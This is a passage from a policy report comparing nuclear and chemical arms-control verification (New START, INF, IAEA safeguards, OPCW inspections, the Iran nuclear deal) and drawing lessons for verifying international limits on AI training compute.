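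Negotiators dealt with this by making the data precise enough for inspectors to check a small part at a time. START I had assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads, whether or not a particular missile carried that many. Under New START, each side reported the actual number. Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, so inspectors could check that the one they were examining was the one on the list.

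The lists also had to stay current. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the American government's guide to the text, explains that even taking a missile out of its launcher for maintenance changed its status, and the owner had to report the change within five days. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. According to *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), the two sides had exchanged over 2,300 notifications, or roughly 2,000 a year, by the time each had made its fifth inspection of 2012.

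The main differences from the INF routine were these:

| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before inspectors arrive | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| When they name the site | At least 4 hours after arrival | Usually within 4 hours of arrival |
| Routine inspections a year | 20, then 15, then 10 | 18 |
| Inspectors each side could list | 200, plus 200 for the factory gates | 300 |
| Check on new missiles | Residents at the factory gate | Notice before a missile leaves the factory |
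| Where disputes went | Special Verification Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |

The 18 annual inspections came in two types. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors compared the missiles, launchers and bombers there with the declared data, and at a missile or submarine base they chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. If the host said an object on the missile was not nuclear, inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, where inspectors checked weapons that were not deployed or confirmed that the owner had eliminated or converted them.

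START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that each Type One inspection under the new treaty accomplished what had previously taken two inspections.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If a state secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the other side inspected ten missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, rising to 88 per cent over two years. If only one missile in a hundred were overloaded, the chance in a year would be about 10 per cent. This is a simplification, since some visits went to bomber bases and the inspecting state would use intelligence to choose its targets. But it suggests that the inspections were good at deterring a large breach of the warhead limit and fairly poor at catching a small one.

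### Why both sides kept letting inspectors in

New START inspections were routine for a decade. In 2011 each side used all 18 of its inspections. By October of the treaty's second year, the Americans had made 14 and the Russians 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce one a day or so later.

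The symmetry between the two sides explains much of this. New START set the same limits for both countries, and their forces were similar enough that each learned about as much from inspections as the other. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles and four times as many sites as the United States, but both countries agreed to eliminate all the missiles the treaty covered, and both had the same inspection rights.

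Each side could also withhold these rights if the other did. If American escorts had kept Russian inspectors waiting at an airfield, American inspectors could have expected the same treatment in Moscow the following week. At Votkinsk, Soviet officials often brought up how the Americans were treating their colleagues in Utah, and the two American commanders flew to Magna to see for themselves. The residents' housing also went up on a similar timetable, and the Americans and Soviets moved in about two weeks apart in April 1989.

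The rules also removed some easy ways to obstruct inspections, so a country that wanted to stop one would generally have had to do so openly. Under New START, a government could object to an inspector on the other side's list only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal charge or a previous expulsion. It could exempt a base from inspection in exceptional circumstances, such as after a natural disaster, but had to explain why. Inspectors had legal immunity much like that of diplomats.

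### How the inspections stopped

Both governments paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia blocked American visits, and in November it postponed a meeting of the commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States declared Russia in violation in January 2023. A month later President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, and Russia also stopped sending data and notifications.

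In response, the United States said in June 2023 that it was no longer facilitating Russian inspections on American territory, and it withheld most of its own notifications. It still told Russia about missile launches and major exercises because separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 covered those (State Department, 2023). Similarly, a US–China channel for AI incidents might outlast a failed limit on AI training if the two governments kept the channel in a separate agreement.

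This time the threat of equal treatment did not bring Russia back. Russia had made its return conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine, and also wanted France and Britain in future talks. Reciprocity protects inspections while both sides value them, and by 2023 Russia seems to have valued its visits to American missile bases less than the leverage it hoped to gain by stopping inspections.

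The United States then had to rely on intelligence, and its findings became vaguer. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying. It did not find a large breach, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) quotes its judgement that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Inspectors had counted covered warheads to help answer this kind of question.

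In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the idea sounded good, but his government did not formally reply. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will work on each other's territory any time soon, and is looking at agreements that states could check by satellite.

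### China's experience of reciprocal inspection

Neither treaty included China, which would have to be one of the two main parties to most proposed AI agreements. China does have some experience of its own from an agreement it signed in April 1997 with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to reduce military forces along their shared borders. The parties limited troops and heavy weapons within 100 kilometres of the frontier, exchanged data about them and accepted inspections. The four former Soviet states acted as one side, which made the agreement more like a bilateral treaty.

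Beijing therefore does not reject reciprocal inspection on principle, but the precedent is limited. Tanks and barracks near a border are much less sensitive than a leading AI laboratory, and China was drawing closer to these neighbours when it let them inspect. China also admits OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants, but they work for an international inspectorate rather than for another state.

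China has no comparable record with the United States. It suspended talks on nuclear risks in 2024 over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. On the day New START expired, China's foreign ministry said the country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations for now, because its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. That objection might be weaker for AI, where the gap is narrower. But if the Chinese government thought China was behind, it could still see a training limit and the accompanying inspections as a way to keep China behind.

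### What would carry over to data centres

Much of this inspection routine would work for chips. Two governments could keep their chip inventories current by reporting each shipment within a few days, and could send teams at short notice to verify the counts. Both sides could sign factual reports and leave arguments about violations to a commission. Magna is a useful precedent because it shows that a private company can keep a busy plant running with a rival power's inspectors at the gate.

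Gate monitoring might suit the factories that make or package advanced chips, since there are few of them and every new chip has to leave through an exit that inspectors could watch. But TSMC makes most of the best chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, so neither the United States nor China could offer access to those factories as the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk. The INF parties had a milder version of this problem because many of their missiles stood in allied countries. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how those countries had to consent before inspectors could visit. American and Chinese companies with data centres abroad would need the same consent from their host countries.

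Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could see chips come and go, but they would miss the computing work, which matters most and arrives and leaves by cable. At Votkinsk, a machine could measure the 20-centimetre difference between a banned missile and a permitted one, whereas a banned training run may look no different from a permitted one.

Short notice would also be much less useful. A base could not easily get rid of its missiles in the nine hours before inspectors arrived, whereas an operator can stop a training run in seconds and load something harmless. Inspectors could still count the chips, because nobody could move 20,000 of them before they arrived. But to learn what the chips had been used for, inspectors would need records that the operator could not rewrite after receiving notice.

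With such records, sampling could work better than it did for warheads. Inspectors had to fly across the world to look at one missile, but checking a stretch of recorded computation might mostly take computer time, so they could check far more than ten samples a year. If a state had falsified 1 per cent of its records, 300 random samples would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record, though inspectors would catch it only if their test could detect it.

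The parties to an AI agreement would also have less time to recover from a breakdown in inspections. Nearly six years passed between the last New START inspections and the end of the treaty, and for most of that time both countries seem to have stayed at or near the limits. Missiles take years to build, and satellites can see many of the launchers. A developer could finish a large training run in three months, and the American and Soviet governments might have spent that long arranging a meeting. Negotiators would have to settle in advance what happens to the chips while inspectors cannot get in, for instance whether the data centres must shut down until the visits resume.

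## Running an international inspectorate: the IAEA and the OPCW

New START inspections ended when one of two governments stopped cooperating. The IAEA and the OPCW are harder to stop because each employs its own inspectors and works for nearly every country in the world. If one state turns the inspectors away, they can keep working elsewhere. The two agencies also work on a larger scale. New START allowed 36 inspections a year, counting both sides, whereas the IAEA made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 locations in 2024.

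The IAEA mainly checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The OPCW oversees a complete ban on chemical weapons, and its inspections of privately owned chemical plants are the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies.

### Accounts, seals and cameras

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks called "safeguards". Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The checks follow a yearly cycle.

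The cycle starts with the state's own accounts. A national authority records how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds, receives and ships, and reports the figures to the IAEA. It also sends the design of each plant, including the layout, the route the material takes and the points where the operator measures it. Inspectors then compare the design with the building itself. NTI, a non-profit group working on nuclear risks, describes this step as a way to confirm that nobody has misused the plant. States once did not have to send a design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for it as soon as a state decides to build, which gives inspectors time to review the planned rooms and pipework before construction.

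Early notice also saves money. In *Viewpoint*, an article by IAEA staff, Madden argues that designers who plan for safeguards from the start can avoid expensive alterations later. The same should hold for data centres. An operator who expected a treaty could leave room for network taps and power sensors now.

During an inspection, the team counts items, measures their radiation, takes samples and compares the results with the plant's books. At plants that handle loose material such as powders and liquids, the IAEA also calculates how much has gone missing:

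*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and ends with 307. The missing 3 kilograms may have been stolen, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. If the typical measurement error over the year is 8 kilograms, or 1 per cent of what came in, a 3-kilogram shortfall is not evidence of theft. A theft would have to be about 26 kilograms, enough for several bombs, for the IAEA to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing it while raising a false alarm at an honest plant no more than one year in twenty. Accounting for computing time has the same weakness.

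Seals and cameras help close this gap between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not prevent this. If the seal is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras, and its staff spent 14,302 days in the field. Many of the instruments send their data straight to headquarters. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency's equipment worked more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and that image-recognition software now helps review camera footage at seven sites in Canada.

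Seals and cameras could go into a data centre more or less as they are. They would show whether anyone had removed chips from a rack or rewired it, but not which software the chips had run.

### How much material, and how fast

The IAEA sets its inspectors a quantity of missing nuclear material to look for and a time in which to find it, because measurement errors make it impossible to be sure that none is missing.

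The quantity is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for material lost during manufacture. The time depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else.

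| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The two numbers together determine how often inspectors should visit. Inspectors need to check a store of plutonium much more often than a store of natural uranium, because a state could use the plutonium in a weapon sooner. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

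These numbers are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its members' expense. Moore concludes that a state might be able to divert enough material for a weapon even if the IAEA met all its targets. Some critics want the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut to about an eighth of their current levels.

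An AI agreement would need a similar pair of numbers. Suppose the parties decided that the smallest secret training run that mattered was 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the run in the earlier example. A state with 20,000 hidden chips would need 90 days to complete it, and a state with 80,000 would need about 23. Inspectors would have to check for hidden work at least that often to catch a run before it finished.

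The nuclear figures are easier to keep fixed than AI figures would be. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA has kept its uranium values since 1980. An AI threshold would go out of date as algorithms improved. Negotiators would have to keep lowering it, and each time they would reopen the argument about cost that has helped keep the IAEA's values unchanged.

The IAEA also decides how to spread its effort within each country. Its staff list the plausible routes by which the state could obtain one significant quantity and estimate how long each would take. They classify a route of up to two years as near-term and one of five years or more as long-term, and they check the short routes and the most sensitive materials most closely. By mid-2025 they had applied the current version of this method to 45 states. Two countries can therefore receive very different numbers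 of visits under the same rules, which some governments might see as discrimination. The IAEA responds that it uses the same method for every state. Reciprocal treaties avoid this dispute by giving both sides equal quotas, but as a result inspectors have gone to places like Magna, where there was little to find.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited the reactors and fuel it had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order.

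After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They discovered a large programme to enrich uranium for bombs. Iraq had been installing electromagnetic enrichment machines at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and developing centrifuges. Some of the secret research had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no right to enter. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying equipment away.

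Iraq had also planned to cheat with declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking. It hoped to finish before inspectors could respond, but the Gulf War stopped the work.

So the accounts were correct, but the declaration was badly incomplete. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, declared or not, but until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on declared plants and had few practical means of looking elsewhere. It could ask for a "special inspection" at another location, though it needed the state's consent or a decision by its governing board. In 1993 it asked for one at two sites in North Korea where it suspected hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

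An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq. Undeclared computing would also be easier to hide than uranium enrichment was. Iraq needed large halls and a great deal of electricity, while a developer can spread 20,000 chips over 40 modest buildings.

### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993, the IAEA began a programme to find out how it could check whether states' declarations were complete. It could make some of the resulting changes under its existing powers. The rest required new powers, so in 1997 its board approved a model text called the Additional Protocol, which each state signs separately.

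A state with the protocol in force must declare to the IAEA not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, certain waste, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for "complementary access" to check these places or resolve a question. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already on a site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. Under that rule, they could have asked to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

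Inspectors can also take environmental samples. They wipe a surface with a clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show that someone enriched uranium beyond the declared level, perhaps years earlier. The IAEA collected 600 such samples in 2023. Besides its own laboratories, it uses 26 others in countries including China, Russia and the United States, so it does not have to rely on a single government's chemists.

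Computing leaves no physical residue for inspectors to sample. Once an operator has wiped the logs, a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that served customers. The wider declarations would work better for chips. They might include orders for high-bandwidth memory, contracts for large amounts of electricity and plans for new data centres, all of which inspectors could compare with the state's inventory.

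The protocol is voluntary, and by the end of June 2025 it was in force for 144 of the 191 states that had safeguards agreements. This affects what the IAEA can conclude about each state at the end of the year. Its conclusions for 2024 were:

| Arrangement | States | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
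| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement, no protocol | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Agreement on specific items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered stayed in peaceful use |
| Voluntary offer (the five recognised nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
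| Original exemption for states with little nuclear material | 15 | None |

Even the first of these, known as the "broader conclusion", means only that the IAEA reviewed all the information it had and found no sign of diversion or hidden activity. The graded wording lets the IAEA decline to vouch for a state without accusing it of anything. It did not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, as the EU noted, because wartime conditions prevented it from verifying some material, but it found nothing that suggested a weapons programme. American officials reporting on New START had to describe a similar uncertainty about Russia, but because Russia was a rival, readers could reasonably wonder how much that affected the wording.

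The 15 states in the last row show how a sensible exemption can become a loophole. In the 1970s the IAEA excused countries with little or no nuclear material from most checks. In 2005 its board decided that the original exemption was a weakness, because the IAEA could not inspect a country to check that it still qualified. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the original exemption. If an AI agreement exempted countries with few chips, inspectors would still need the right to visit and count the chips.

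### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

IAEA inspectors report to the Director General, who heads the agency's permanent staff, the secretariat. If they find a violation, the Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board votes on whether the violation amounts to "non-compliance". If it does, the board calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can also cut off the IAEA's technical help. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that every country must apply, or authorise the use of force.

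The IAEA's board first found a state, Iraq, in non-compliance in July 1991. It made the same finding about Iran in June 2025.

The staff supply the evidence, and governments decide what it means. The missile treaties worked similarly, in that officers signed a factual report and left their governments to argue over it. But a majority of the board can reach a finding against a state's wishes, whereas the INF Treaty's commission effectively had two sides, and either could prevent agreement.

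The last step again favours the strongest states, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto action in the Security Council. An AI inspectorate with the same structure could find that the United States or China had broken a training limit, but it could not get the Council to punish either. The finding would still give other states grounds to respond on their own, which might matter a lot if some of them supplied the offender with chips or chipmaking machines.

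### The strongest states only volunteer

Those same five countries are the nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they tested a weapon before 1967. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, but each has made a "voluntary offer" to the IAEA. The state lists civilian plants or materials, and the IAEA chooses which to check. The state can later withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of its agreement.

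The five nuclear-weapon states offered to accept IAEA inspections partly to reassure countries without nuclear weapons, which worried that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage. These inspections provide no information about how many warheads the five states have. The IAEA's stated objective in these countries is only to detect material leaving the selected plants in ways that the agreements do not allow.

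This limits the IAEA's value as a precedent for an AI inspectorate. The agency has shown that an international body can check civilian nuclear material in well over a hundred countries without declared arsenals, but it has never checked a superpower's weapons. The two countries with the most important AI companies are both on the exempt list, so an AI agreement that copied the exemption would leave out most of the world's largest training runs.

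The OPCW is more encouraging on this point. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states, applies the same rules to all of them. The United States, Russia and China all admit its inspectors. They accepted equal treatment in return for a ban that also applied to their rivals, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

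### Inspecting private chemical plants

Many of the ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, and can be turned into mustard gas in a single reaction. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use large quantities of it to make plastics. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not ban these chemicals, so they made companies account for them.

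The convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers actual weapons, such as sarin, and their closest ingredients. States may make only small amounts of these, for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. Most plants that inspectors visit fall into the other categories:

| Plant | Usual threshold for inspection | Notice before arrival | Longest visit |
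|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The last category exists because a plant that makes pesticides may have equipment that could make a nerve agent. It covers thousands of sites that have never handled a listed chemical.

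Every OPCW member state has a national authority that collects companies' figures, submits them to the OPCW in a yearly declaration and escorts the inspectors. This spares a company from negotiating with a foreign body and makes the government answerable if the company lies.

When a team arrives, the plant's staff brief it for up to three hours. The inspectors walk through the areas where workers receive, store and process the chemicals, read the relevant records, and may have samples analysed. They check whether the plant's activities match the declaration and look for any sign of a Schedule 1 chemical. At a Schedule 2 plant, they also check that nobody is diverting the chemicals. The analysis software can run in a mode that reports only substances relevant to the convention, so the team need not learn what else the company makes. Before leaving, the inspectors go over their preliminary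 findings with their hosts, much as the officers at Rechitsa did.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 of these industry inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 sites were eligible. Inspectors therefore visited the average site about once every twenty years, and riskier sites more often. This thin coverage works tolerably well because a weapons programme would need more than one misused plant, and because a company caught lying to its own government faces penalties at home.

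Like chemical companies, AI companies are private, guard valuable secrets, and use dangerous equipment mostly for lawful purposes. Chemical companies nevertheless came to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their representatives took part in the negotiations, and governments tested the inspections at working plants before signing the text in 1993. Governments could also test inspections at a few volunteer data centres long before agreeing on an AI treaty.

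A chemical plant is easier to inspect than a data centre. Its pipes and vessels hold residues, and converting it to make a forbidden product takes time and often special equipment. Inspectors also look for known substances, which instruments can identify. A data centre can switch to a different computation in seconds, and inspectors might have to examine the code and data that the company most wants to protect to check whether a training run was lawful. An AI inspectorate could copy the OPCW's national authorities, notice periods and factual reports, but it would need a substitute for chemical analysis, such as the hashed records and sealed computers that engineers are now trying to build.

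### Watching stockpiles destroyed

The OPCW has done its most complete work on declared weapons. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it in Russia and the United States. Inspectors checked the stocks against the declarations, then stayed at the destruction plants throughout their operation. They watched the process directly and through cameras and other instruments.

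The convention set a 2007 deadline for destruction, which states could extend to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both years after the final deadline. Inspectors continued to verify the destruction despite the delay, and neither country used it as a reason to leave the convention.

Watching declared weapons being destroyed was the easy part of verification, as it was with missiles under the INF Treaty, because the owner wanted the inspectors to see it. This could not show that the owner had declared everything, and inspectors later came to doubt that Syria had. An AI agreement might include a similar task if the parties decided to destroy surplus chips or dismantle a data centre. Inspectors could watch a machine shred the chips and cross their serial numbers off the inventory.

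### How a challenge inspection works

The missile treaties gave inspectors no right to visit a site that the other side had never declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention does. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including military bases and private property, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The accusing state sends a request to the Director-General and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. It has to explain what it suspects and what the suspicion rests on.
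2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 states, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.
3. The Director-General tells the accused state which site the team will visit at least 12 hours before the team lands in the country.
4. Within 12 hours of the landing, the accused state has to begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can watch the exits themselves.
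5. The two sides negotiate over the perimeter and over what the team may see. The team must get inside within 108 hours of landing, and may then stay for up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend the visit.

An OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 members of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This favours inspection, because international bodies find it much easier to do nothing than to gather that many votes so quickly. With the IAEA's special inspections, by contrast, the board has to act if the state refuses. To discourage false accusations, the OPCW council reviews each case afterwards and can consider making an accuser who abused the procedure pay some of the cost.

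No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the timetable would hold up.

A bilateral agreement could not copy the council, because there would be no neutral members to vote. The United States and China could allow each other a fixed number of challenges a year, which neither could block, or let a few third countries screen the challenges. An inspectorate with many members has an advantage, because an accusation that has got past the council looks less like harassment by a rival.

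The timing would also have to change for AI. A state may learn which site the inspectors want to see 12 hours before they land, and have another 108 hours before they get inside, or five days in all. Traces of nerve agent can survive a five-day clean-up. Guards at the gate would notice lorries carrying away drums or server racks, but not an operator deleting files or sending a finished model over a network. A challenge inspection for AI would therefore have to freeze the site's records, and probably its network connections, as soon as the inspection is requested. That would be possible at a declared site with sealed recording equipment. At an undeclared site, where challenge inspections are most useful, inspectors would have only the chips, the staff and any data the operator had failed to erase.

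### Which IAEA tools might work for AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for a counterpart to each in model development and in compute. Krawec leaves aside the frequent debate over whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", an idea many writers on AI policy dismiss because AI differs so much from uranium. The study assesses how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would want it, and whether it could be ready within a year. Krawec discusses three of them in detail and rates one high, one medium and one low.

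Krawec gives a high rating to an AI version of the IAEA's database of public information, because independent researchers could start building it immediately without permission from any government or company. The IAEA's database collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. An AI version could gather model releases, patents, research papers and shipping records for chips. Epoch AI is already doing part of this work by trying to trace who owns the world's chips.

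Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Since 1993, states have been able to tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate, and to report more often. AI developers already publish documents describing new models and their risks. Krawec suggests that they add incidents of misuse, the results of red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and news of outside audits. Companies would have to be willing to do this, although a government could encourage them by threatening to legislate. The IAEA gets more from voluntary reports than a reader gets from company documents, because it can compare the reports with its inspectors' findings and public sources instead of taking them on trust.

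The hardware inventory is the only tool rated low. Nuclear plant operators must give the IAEA an itemised list of their material, with its type, quantity, form and location. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of everything in a data centre, from chips and memory to network and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound but unlikely to be adopted soon, because it would require a central body with the power to make companies report, and no such body exists.

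These ratings measure how soon someone could start, not how much the tool would reveal. The database is easy to build because it uses only published information, but a state hiding a data centre would try to publish nothing about it. The inventory is the hardest of the three to obtain and the most useful for verifying a limit on training, because inspectors need it before they can account for any computing time.

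The obstacle to counting AI chips is more political than it looks. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged exact lists of their missiles in 1987 without a central body, because each government could compel its own military to provide the information. Washington and Beijing could likewise order their companies to list their chips, and then exchange the lists. An international body would become necessary if other countries wanted to rely on the counts, or if too many states owned large numbers of chips for them to check one another in pairs.

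## Handing a deal between rivals to an agency: the Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and in return China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is the leading example of delegation, because the IAEA checked Iran's compliance without being a party to the deal. The IAEA had inspected Iran under an ordinary safeguards agreement since the 1970s, so it already had staff who knew the plants.

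### Why the parties chose the IAEA

The United States could not send its own inspectors because Iran would not admit them. The agreement, in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, says that Iran would generally accept IAEA inspectors from countries that had diplomatic relations with it, which the United States had not had since 1980. Abbas Araghchi, then Iran's deputy foreign minister, told members of parliament that this ruled out Americans and Canadians, according to CBS News' *Iran voices conditions for U.N. nuclear inspections*. In an interview transcribed by The Intercept (2015), Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, confirmed that the IAEA teams would include no Americans.

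Elliott Abrams, a former White House official, thought the American negotiators should have refused this condition, Daily Alert reported. Trevor Findlay of Harvard's Belfer Center took the opposite view in an NPR report carried by WFDD. He recalled that Americans on UN inspection teams in Iraq had caused political trouble, and doubted that American inspectors would help in Iran.

The parties also needed findings they could all accept. Russia and China could easily have dismissed a violation reported by American officers, and the US Congress would hardly have relied on a Russian report that Iran was complying. PJ Media (2015) reported that Rice told CNN the IAEA would inspect on behalf of the United States and the rest of the international community.

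Reciprocal inspection would have made little sense, because only Iran had accepted nuclear limits. The other parties owed Iran sanctions relief, and no inspectorate checked whether they delivered it. If Iran thought they had not, it could complain to a working group made up of the parties themselves.

### What inspectors could check, and what it cost

For ten years Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. For 15 years it could not enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a level suited to power-station fuel, or keep more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, with its wider declarations and short-notice access, before its parliament had ratified it. On top of that, the IAEA received powers that it does not normally have:

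| Extra monitoring in Iran | Duration |
|---|---|
| Access to the Natanz enrichment site, daily if requested | 15 years |
| Electronic seals, and instruments that measure enrichment continuously | 15 years or longer |
| A fixed timetable for getting into suspect sites | 15 years |
| Surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows, and of the machines that make them | 20 years |
| Tracking of uranium ore concentrate from the mills onwards | 25 years |

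The measures in the last two rows were the most inventive. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, so a state might build centrifuges unobserved and install them in a secret hall. In Iran, inspectors could count and number every rotor tube, including those inside finished machines. To run a hidden enrichment plant, Iran would also have needed a hidden supply of rotors and ore. Tracking AI chips from the factory relies on the same idea, since a secret data centre needs a secret source of chips.

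The agreement also kept a small role for state-to-state checks. Iran had to buy nuclear equipment through a channel that the parties supervised. Under *JCPOA Annex IV* (EEAS), a country that sold Iran equipment that also had ordinary industrial uses could send officials there to check that the buyer was using it as promised. A government that sold AI chips to a rival could ask for the same right, even if an international body did the rest of the inspecting.

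The IAEA (2016) put the extra cost of inspections under the agreement at €9.2 million a year, or about €138 million over 15 years. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, had warned in *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal* that it could reach $36 million a year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Iran still became the second most expensive country to inspect, after Japan, and member states covered the whole extra cost for 2016 with donations.

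The IAEA had more difficulty finding experienced inspectors than money. Iran agreed to raise the number of inspectors cleared for entry to between 130 and 150, though only a few would be in the country at once. The IAEA planned to move 18 experienced inspectors from other divisions and train replacements, according to *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A new AI inspectorate would have no other divisions from which to move experienced inspectors.

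The IAEA made 402 inspections in Iran in 2016, up from 211 in 2013. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank critical of the agreement, objected in a policy brief that a count of visits means little without the number of days inspectors spent in Iran (FDD, 2017). IAEA figures from June 2016 suggest that those days had roughly doubled too.

### Twenty-four days to enter a suspect site

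If the IAEA suspected secret work at an undeclared location, it first had to give Iran its reasons and ask for an explanation. If Iran's answer did not satisfy the agency, it could send a written request for access. The two sides then had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way to settle the matter.

If Iran and the agency could not settle a dispute over access within 14 days, it went to the Joint Commission, a committee of the agreement's eight parties. The commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to do it, for a total of 24 days. The commission usually needed consensus, but five votes were enough on access, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. When the United States left, the remaining Western members were one vote short, so its withdrawal weakened the inspection procedure as well as the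 agreement as a whole.

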